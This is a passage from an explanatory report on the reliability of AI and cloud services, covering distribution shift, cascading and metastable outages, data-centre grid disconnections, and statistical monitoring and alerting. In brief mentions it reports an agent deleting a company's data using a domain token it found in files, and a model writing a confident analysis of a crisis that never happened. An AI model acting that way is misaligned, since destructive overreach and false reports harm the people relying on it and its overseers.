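Even a huge test is weak evidence if its inputs differ from those in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not predict a program's reliability at one site from tests designed for another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two. In machine learning, this problem is called distribution shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had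 drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer in the training photographs. But a doctor who consulted the model before making a diagnosis would not have drawn them yet.

D'Amour and colleagues also identified a problem called underspecification. Many different models may fit the training data and do equally well on the standard test, and engineers can end up with any one of them. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random numbers used to start training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The average fell because of distribution shift, while the wider spread is a sign of underspecification.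 A classifier's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images.

The team found the same pattern in a medical model intended for real use. The performance of ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test. A hospital with that camera could have received a better or worse version by chance, and could not have told which from the standard test scores.

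An additional test on shifted data helps, but a single good result may be an accident, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out. The paper adds that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

Those experiments are several years old and mostly concern models that classify images or short texts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on agents built on language models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. To measure consistency, they ran the same task several times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

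The study measured robustness by comparing an agent's success rate under changed conditions with its ordinary rate. The changes included rewording instructions without altering their meaning, reordering the fields in the data and altering the interfaces of the agent's tools. Such changes are common in ordinary use, and a human clerk would hardly notice most of them. The study covers only two sets of benchmark tasks and no deliberate attacks, and stronger models have appeared since. It still shows that a rising benchmark score is not enough to conclude that an agent will behave consistently.

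Sometimes the difference between test and use is much simpler, as when Anthropic's employees and the public were using different versions of Claude Code.

### Systems that change after testing

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Derek M. Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini agreed with the RAND conclusion about self-driving cars but pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure rate varies over time, engineers must test even more, because they have to measure the rate separately for each period.

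Updates are the most obvious change. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do. They cited evidence that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Anthropic's compiler fault surfaced after such a repair.

Strictly speaking, every update resets the rule of three's count of clean tests to zero. In practice, an engineer who can show that a change affects only one isolated part can keep much of the earlier evidence. This is harder to show for a language model, because a small change in its instructions can affect unrelated abilities. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages made Claude worse at programming.

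New users can turn a tolerable fault into a serious one without any change to the software. A one-in-a-million fault appears about once every ten days at 100,000 requests a day, but 100 times a day at 100 million. New users may also make different requests from earlier ones. Growth alone can overload a safeguard, as it did with Waymo's remote checks.

Connecting a new tool to an agent creates combinations that nobody has tested. An agent with ten tools can use them in 45 pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. For instance, PocketOS's token for managing web domains became more dangerous once an agent could search the company's files and find it.

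Operators can repeat the most important tests after each change and make fewer changes at once, so that a new fault is easier to trace. They cannot avoid changes altogether, because a system without security updates remains open to known attacks.

### What engineers can foresee

Many of the failures in the earlier cases did not require an enormous test to find. Waymo could have calculated how long the queue for its remote workers would grow if a whole district lost its traffic lights. Someone at Railway could have noticed that its two routes for deleting a volume had different safeguards. Kalra and Paddock also saw a role for testing. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, together with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

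Four established methods address different parts of the problem:

| Method | What engineers do | Problems it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Break one or more parts on purpose and watch how the rest responds | Coinciding conditions, and rare events that engineers can name |
| Stress tests | Try extreme loads, unusual inputs or particular groups of users | Use that differs from the test |
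| Formal verification | Prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification | Rare events and coinciding conditions |
| Staged rollout | Release a change to a small share of users or machines first | Changes after testing, differences in use and some rare events |

Fault injection lets engineers cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for a rare event. Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return errors to see whether an agent would try again, find another way or give up. The method takes few resources to use on agents, but engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of.

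Stress tests have a similar limit. D'Amour and colleagues suggest comparing a model's results for different groups, testing it on data that differ in a known way, and slightly changing single inputs to see whether the answer changes when it should not. These tests would expose a weakness on a new type of camera only if someone thought to include that camera. Passing an extreme test is less reassuring for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50, but a program that handles 10,000 requests at once may still fail on a particular combination of 37. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regarded stress testing as a way to find bugs, not a measure of reliability.

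A formal proof can cover every input, including those no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the proof may contain an error and that the formal description may not match the real world. Programs that check each step of a proof have greatly reduced the first risk but not the second. Nobody has a complete specification of a good chatbot answer, so formal verification is more useful for the software around a model. For example, engineers could try to prove that a token created for managing web domains can never be used to delete a disk.

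Staged rollout replaces the artificial test with real use on a small scale. If a service with 100 million requests a day sends 1% of its traffic to a new version, that version handles a million requests a day. A fault that affects one request in a million then has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But someone has to recognise the fault when it appears. Anthropic's staged releases did not catch the faults of 2025. A short rollout can also miss a fault that depends on the date or on the load from all users.

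Engineers can also design a service so that its safety depends less on any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cited British guidelines for nuclear power under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final offers similar protection, since a customer who notices in time can recover the data even if no test predicted why an agent would delete it.

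## How does a small fault become a large outage?

A small fault becomes a large outage mainly by overloading the parts that still work, or by breaking something that many services share. Safeguards stop most faults before either happens, but a safeguard can also spread the damage. These mechanisms are much older than AI, and they affect AI services through the computers, networks and power supplies those services run on.

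### Overload and retries

Suppose ten servers share a service's work equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its requests and run at 89%. If two fail, the remaining eight run at 100%, and if three fail, the remaining seven would have to run at 114%. They cannot keep up, so one soon crashes or stops answering in time, and the other six would have to run at 133%. This is called a cascading failure, which spreads because the parts still working take on the load of those that stopped.

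N servers running at a fraction u of their capacity can lose N × (1 − u) servers before the rest are full. Ten servers at 80% can lose two, and ten at 50% can lose five. Running at 50% is safer, but the operator pays for five servers' worth of idle capacity when nothing has failed.

Delays grow well before the servers are full. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a request takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as it would on an idle server, where u is the fraction of capacity in use. If ten servers are running at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other nine must run at 89% to carry the same load. A request then takes nine times as long as on an idle server, up from five times, so losing one server nearly doubles the delay.

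A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends its request again. This works well after a brief network glitch, but during an overload it adds work when the servers can least handle it. If programs retry up to three times and every attempt fails, the service receives four times its normal number of requests. Retries also multiply when services call one another. Suppose a phone app calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. If each caller makes up to four attempts, one tap can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

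A retry by an AI agent can waste more work and do more harm than an ordinary retry. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, points out that by the time an agent's request fails, the agent may have worked for minutes, called several tools and made some changes. If it starts again, it may therefore repeat a payment as well as the computation.

### Outages that outlast their trigger

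Retries can keep a service down after engineers have repaired the original fault. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes such cases. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's normal reactions, such as retries, then form a loop that keeps it there.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A fault reduces its capacity for ten minutes, and a long queue forms. When the fault ends, the servers work through the queue in order, but the programs that sent the oldest requests have already stopped waiting. The servers therefore spend their time on answers that nobody will use, while the programs keep retrying. With four attempts for each request, the 800 requests become 3,200 a second, and the queue never clears. To recover, engineers have to turn users away until fewer than 250 new requests arrive each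 second, although the same servers handled 800 before the fault.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes an outage that can occur without retries. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach a database built for 300. An empty cache normally refills from the database's answers, so a database too busy to answer also delays the cache's recovery. Operators accept this risk because the cache saves a great deal of money on ordinary days.

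Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. About 45% of the triggers were latent defects or engineers' mistakes, such as bad configuration changes. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by rejecting requests. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

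The AWS figure is the best evidence that the problem matters, because the 22 cases alone cannot show how common it is. The team searched specifically for metastable failures and had to judge some of them from incomplete reports. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes such failures as rare and says that existing safeguards stop or limit the vast majority of faults. Brooker (2021), an engineer who welcomed the original paper, thought it overstated the idea's novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

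One remedy is to limit retries. If the programs in the first example could add no more than 10% to the load by retrying, the service would receive at most 880 requests a second after the repair and would recover without help. Programs can also wait longer before each new attempt, and servers can discard requests whose senders have given up. Isaacs and colleagues propose combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a system is vulnerable.

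### Shared dependencies

Companies often protect themselves by arranging a second or third supplier. Suppose three AI providers are each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together for one-billionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001), or about 0.03 seconds a year.

Suppose that all three providers rely on one network supplier, which is down 0.01% of the time. When it fails, they all go down, so they are down together for at least 53 minutes a year. The supplier is ten times as reliable as any of the providers, but sharing it makes a joint outage 100,000 times as likely. A customer who can switch among the three is still much safer than one with a single provider, but far less safe than the first calculation suggests.

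Different companies' services can depend on the same supplier, and their customers may not know it. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Several services at Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects other companies' websites, also failed because they used storage that depended on Google Cloud. Tauschek concludes that buying from both vendors had not given customers two independent services. Tools needed during an outage can also depend on the service that failed. When Amazon's S3 storage service failed in 2017, the console for updating AWS's public status page failed with it.

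An outage at one provider can also overload others, even if they share no supplier. If three equal providers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, its customers may switch to the other two, which would then each need to run at 120%. A backup plan that is sensible for each customer can therefore fail when many customers use it at once.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within a few hours. The times come from Tauschek's account:

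| Service | Incident began (US Eastern time) | Incident ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | Identified, but not disclosed |
| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | Shortly after 1 p.m. | None |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | None |

Outside monitoring also recorded failures in Google's Gemini between about 10:45 and 11:15 a.m., but Google listed no incident. Nobody has shown a common cause. Tauschek noted that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare reported no broad outage that would explain all the failures, and that the outages may have been unrelated. He also suggested that users and automatic retries may have moved from one provider to the next.

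The timing only partly fits the explanation that users displaced from one service overloaded another. The incidents at Claude and Grok began four minutes apart, which left little time for the users of one to overload the other. ChatGPT's began more than an hour later, so displaced users could have contributed to it. But a company may open an incident some time after the trouble starts, so even the order is uncertain.

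The three services may have failed on the same day by coincidence. If each had a serious outage on 12 days a year, independently of the others, all three would have one on the same day about once in 77 years. At 36 days a year, it would happen about once in three years. The overlap by itself is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, because the likelihood of coincidence depends heavily on how often each service fails alone.

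### One model, many decisions

A shared AI model can cause harm without going offline. If several banks buy the same fraud model, its mistakes may affect the same customers at every bank. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can destroy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without an unexpected shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. They choose in a random order, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list. If the second firm used its own judgement, it would get a fresh opinion of the remaining applicants, which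 might correct a mistake in the shared ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, the loss of that independent opinion can outweigh the gain in accuracy. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses later does better if its competitor's ranking was less accurate, because a better applicant is then more likely to remain. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, although they would hire better people on average if neither did.

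Sharing an algorithm hurts only when the improvement in accuracy is too small to make up for the lost independence. A perfect shared algorithm would pick the two best applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a different model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Even if the average loss is small, every firm could still reject the same few people.

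*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures that kind of harm by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people and the failures are independent, all three should fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail the same 2% of people, the ratio is 20.

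In their experiments on three datasets, systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Adding a simple final layer to an unchanged model consistently led to more shared failures than retraining the model. The team tested models that are now old and small, so the effects may differ in size for current language models. The measure would still be useful to a regulator, because each bank could report a low error rate while the same customers lost access to every bank.

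### Safeguards that make an outage worse

On 23 July 2026, a safeguard prolonged an outage at OpenAI (2026). According to the company, a supplier's maintenance system unintentionally extended routine work to additional network devices. This removed routes that directed traffic through part of the supplier's network, and requests between OpenAI's services began to fail or time out. Some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex saw errors from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time.

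OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region at about 8:49 a.m., and the supplier reversed the change. The company gives two times for the initial recovery, 11:16 a.m. and about 11:26 a.m. Then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic to make it unusable, activated in more regions and dropped traffic. Engineers had to get the protection lifted on critical systems and increase network limits. All services had recovered by about 2:26 p.m., roughly three hours after the initial recovery and nearly seven hours after the outage began.

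OpenAI does not explain why the protection activated. Traffic can resemble an attack when engineers have moved it or when it returns all at once after an outage, but the account does not establish that this happened. OpenAI mentions no AI decision in the maintenance or the protection, so this was a failure of conventional automation that disrupted an AI service. The company is now working with the supplier on faster and more precise protection and clearer warnings about limits. It also plans to rehearse losing a region and recovering it. The rehearsals may matter more, because the second wave came from an interaction between two separate systems.

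### When data centres leave the grid

Data centres are now large enough to disturb the electricity grid they depend on. *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes one such event. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line automatically disconnected and then made several attempts to reconnect, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused further dips in voltage, six in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

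Data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through voltage dips. Many also had a control that counted the dips and typically switched the building to backup power after three within a minute, until somebody reconnected it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, data centres dropped about 1,500 MW, none of which was disconnected by the grid's own equipment.

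A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power stations keep producing electricity nobody is using, which raises frequency and voltage. The effects in 2024 were mild. Frequency reached 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. But grid planners had prepared only for losing a large power station, not so many customers at once.

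A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, a mechanical failure removed another high-voltage line from service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to switch as well. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures and almost 4% of demand on its system. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

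In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, argues that companies caused the problem by copying similar designs from site to site without coordinating them with one another or with the grid. In Savalia's view, no individual setting was wrong, and each data centre successfully protected its computers. Savalia's industry wants a say in the new rules, but NERC's review supports the main point, attributing most of the 2024 loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counting controls.

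AI contributes to these events indirectly, by increasing the number and size of data centres and so the amount of demand that can disappear at once. NERC did not report how much of the lost demand came from AI, and data centres also store files and run ordinary software. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) notes that the drops in demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond. The equipment therefore needs the right settings before an event, though better monitoring can help engineers understand what happened.

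NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (4 May 2026) set out seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting the settings of data centres' protective equipment, simulating how a site would react to a fault, testing new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal, and installing disturbance recorders. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions. An earlier survey had found that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data-centre customers.

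On 16 July, six days before the larger event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, required the first binding standards by 31 December in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes the draft standards, which would cover sites of 50 MW or more. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

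PJM expects the first standards to leave out the most relevant requirement, which is how large a disturbance a data centre must withstand before it may disconnect. That requirement is due in 2027. Texas's own requirements took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026. Staying connected has a drawback, as Savalia acknowledges, because it lets a disturbance travel further into the building, and some existing equipment cannot cope with that.

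### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and identified two dangerous properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have an accident eventually, though not necessarily often. He also warned that adding a safety device creates new interactions.

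In the Virginia event of 2024, the line and the data centres reacted as their engineers intended, but their combined reactions removed 1,260 MW in a moment. Safety devices can also cause harm, as when attack protection disrupted OpenAI.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine cannot. The operators then lose their skill through lack of practice, but still have to take over when the situation is unusually difficult. Highly reliable automation may therefore increase the training its operators need. Amazon had a version of this problem in 2017. According to Tauschek, recovery from the S3 outage took more than four hours because nobody had fully restarted some of S3's large systems for years.

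Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing.

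The two sides disagreed most directly about authority. Perrow thought that tight coupling required strict central control, while complexity required people on the spot to use their judgement, and that no organisation could do both well. The Berkeley researchers observed crews doing both, following the formal hierarchy in quiet periods and deferring to whoever had the relevant expertise when the pace increased. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the official safety record implied and sided mostly with Perrow.

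Neither theory settles the question for cloud and AI services. The Berkeley remedies are harder to apply because an outage may involve a model developer, a cloud company and an electricity grid operator with no common authority, whereas an aircraft carrier has one commander and a crew that trains together. But engineers can loosen the coupling in software much more easily than in a nuclear reactor, by keeping spare capacity, limiting retries or rolling out changes more slowly.

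Perrow's argument is also weaker once somebody has explained an accident. NERC published its review of the 2024 event in January 2025. Data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of load again the following month, and more than twice as much in July 2026. By then the danger was known, but data centres were still not subject to NERC's reliability standards.

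## How does an operator detect a failure while the system is running?

An operator detects a failure by recording how a system behaves, comparing the record with normal behaviour and alerting somebody who can act. This works well when a service crashes or slows down, but much less well when it keeps running and gives wrong answers. Users are often the first to notice those failures.

### What operators record

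Most operators record how many requests failed, how long the others took and how close the computers were to full capacity. An AI service also needs records of the model's inputs and outputs. For agents, Sidhu and colleagues add records of the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, because investigators need these to find where its behaviour departed from what people intended.

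*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. Loud failures produce an error code, a crash or a timeout, so ordinary monitoring catches them and engineers repair them. Silent failures pass every health check and can persist for a long time, so any list of known faults probably includes too few of them.

*Evaluation Blindness* gives an example that combines the experience of several companies. A language model began writing longer answers, which were all valid but took up more storage and made users wait. No alarm covered answer length, although recording it would have cost very little. The team therefore noticed the change only three weeks later, while reviewing a backlog of support tickets.

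Recording everything takes a lot of storage, however. *Ontology‐Driven Observability* (Vijayanathan and Sanchez-Silva, 2026) describes monitoring at Netflix that handles 38 million events a second. At one kilobyte each, a day's events would fill about 3,300 one-terabyte disks. Operators can save space by keeping every error but only a sample of everything else. With a 1% sample, a fault that affects 50 requests without raising an error has only about a 40% chance of appearing in the record.

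Logs also raise privacy problems, since people tell chatbots about their health and finances. Removing names does not fully solve this, because an attacker can sometimes work out whose data it is. But strict limits on access can slow an investigation, as Anthropic's privacy rules did when it searched for the faults that degraded Claude in 2025. As a compromise, an operator can record a few properties of each conversation, such as its length and language, and then delete the text. The operator may then be able to detect a change but not explain it.

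### Thresholds and alerts

The simplest monitor raises an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Microsoft, in which the monitor marks a service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of its calls fail within 60 minutes. The alert names the service, counts each type of error and links to a troubleshooting guide. In this example, one listed error showed that an application's secret keys had expired, which caused the incident.

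A fixed alarm threshold can cause frequent false alarms on a service with few calls and miss real failures on a service with many. Suppose 2% of calls normally fail and the monitor raises an alarm when the hourly failure rate exceeds 4%. A service with 100 calls an hour will exceed 4% by chance in about one hour out of 20, which means more than one false alarm a day. A service with 10,000 calls an hour will almost never exceed 4% by chance, but if its failure rate rises to 3%, another 100 calls will fail every hour without triggering an alarm.

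Raising the threshold for quiet services would prevent the false alarms but could hide real failures. Ranganathan and colleagues found that low traffic and permissive thresholds delayed detection on Microsoft's AI platform. They recommend thresholds that adjust to each service's normal behaviour.

The alert usually goes to the engineer on call. It helps if the alert identifies the faulty service. In Chen and colleagues' data, about 9% of incidents detected by monitors had to move to another team, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people.

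Alarms can fail as well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a nine-hour outage of a personal-assistant agent in which three alarms failed separately. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the messages, another program logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking. In the same system, 67 automatic checks had contained no working code for months and passed every time. Wu now tests each new alarm by deliberately causing the fault it should detect.

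### Comparing live inputs with a reference sample

Counting errors does not reveal distribution shift, but an operator can look for it directly by comparing live inputs with a reference sample, such as the data used to test the model. One common measure, which banks use for credit-scoring models, is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the inputs into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

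where aᵢ is the share of live inputs in band i and eᵢ is the share of reference inputs in that band. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has moved in either direction. For example, a bank might compare the sizes of the payments its fraud model checks:

| Payment | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
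| £10 to £50 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| £50 to £200 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Over £200 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.098 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 means a major shift. Here the share of large payments has doubled, but the index is still just below 0.1. The rule also makes no adjustment for sample size. Even if nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, chance produces an average index of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n is the number of live inputs. With ten bands and 100 payments, that average is 0.09.

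The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes sample size into account and needs no bands. For every possible value, it compares the share of inputs at or below that value in the two samples. The largest difference is called D. With n inputs in one sample and m in the other, D is statistically significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

In the bank's example, the share of payments up to £50 fell from 70% to 60%, so D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 payments in each sample, the limit is 0.061, so the test detects the change. With a million in each, the limit is 0.0019, and the test would also flag differences too small to matter. The operator still has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

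Neither method shows whether the model's answers have become worse. Christmas shopping, for example, may change the inputs by bringing larger payments that the model still handles well. A server fault can also make the answers worse while the inputs stay the same, as happened to Claude in 2025.

### Noticing that answers have become worse

The most direct way to detect worse answers is to grade a sample of them. Suppose 1% of answers are normally bad, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 1.2%. The number of answers to grade is

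n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the higher one. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. The answer is about 16,000. A rise to 2% would take only about 800 graded answers, because the number needed depends on the square of the difference.

Grading 16,000 answers at two minutes each would take one person more than 13 weeks of full-time work. But for a service that gives a million answers a day, a rise in the share of bad answers from 1% to 1.2% adds 2,000 bad answers a day.

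An AI model can grade faster but makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly marks 1% of the good ones as bad. The measured rate would then rise from 1.79% to 1.95%, and the operator would need about 45,000 grades to detect the rise. That may still be cheaper than human grading, but only if the grader does not change. Wu's system used a language model to review its output each day. The reviewer found real problems, but it also had bugs and once wrongly reported that a complete text had been cut off.

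Testing once after 16,000 answers is also slow if the decline is severe. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, lets the operator check after every batch. It adds up small excesses that would look like chance on any single day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of bad answers on day t, and μ is the usual number. The allowance k is normally half the increase the operator wants to detect. The total S starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long run of good days does not hide a later increase in bad answers. The operator investigates when S exceeds a limit, h.

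Suppose a company grades 2,000 answers a day and usually finds 20 bad ones. A rise to 1.2% would mean 24, so k is 2, and the company sets h at 20. The chart might then develop like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 25 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 26 | 22 | 28 | 25 |
| S | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 22 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, although no single day is very unusual. With these settings, the chart would take about ten days on average to detect the rise and would give a false alarm roughly once a year. If the company instead raised an alarm only on days with at least 34 bad answers, it would have about as many false alarms but would need about a month to detect the rise.

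The chart depends on a stable baseline. If answers are always worse at weekends, or a new group of users asks harder questions, S can rise without any fault in the system.

### False alarms

Some monitors judge individual sessions, for example to find an agent that is about to do something destructive. Real failures are so rare among sessions that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a million sessions include 10 real failures, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, engineers will spend about 168 hours to find 9 failures. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.0009% of normal sessions.

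Computer security teams have had too many false alerts for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. People who receive so many false alerts may overlook a real one. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes the same risk at a large internet company with more than 200 systems, where some thresholds were so low that normal fluctuations set off alerts continuously.

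A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If a slower, more thorough check keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain, as long as the two checks do not tend to make the same mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at AI companies, where fast filters screen every input and output, slower programs analyse whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically review the logs for failures the filters missed.

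### How operators find failures in practice

The largest field study uses Microsoft's incident database. Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, identifying them by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the title. They compared these with an equal number of incidents in other cloud services and classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

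| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitor alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to limit the damage (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Both customers and Microsoft's engineers reported incidents. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why monitors missed so many. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Some failures are also hard to detect automatically. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was a bad answer or a malfunctioning content filter, with no error message.

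The false-alarm rate of 11.0% is far below the 99% in the example of a million sessions. One likely reason is that monitors such as the one with the 4% threshold measure an hour of traffic rather than a single session. Averaging over many calls removes much of the noise, but it can hide a failure that affects only a few people.

This study ends in early 2024, and AI services have matured since then. Ranganathan and colleagues' newer study found a higher automatic detection rate, 74% compared with 61.7%, but this does not show that monitoring improved, because the newer study covers one platform and excludes minor incidents. About three-quarters of its incidents involved a general server error, which is easy to detect. In almost half of all the incidents, engineers only watched, often because the fault cleared by itself, but each incident still took up their time.

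The newer study has better data on how long the damage lasted than on how quickly anyone noticed it. In April 2025, engineers brought three-quarters of the incidents under control within about 32 hours of their start. In May, the same share took about 49 hours, which the researchers attribute to manual repairs.

Silent failures can last much longer. Wu documented 22 in the personal-assistant system over eight weeks, and they had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but a person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures. In one case, an error message ended up in the notes a language model was summarising, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened.

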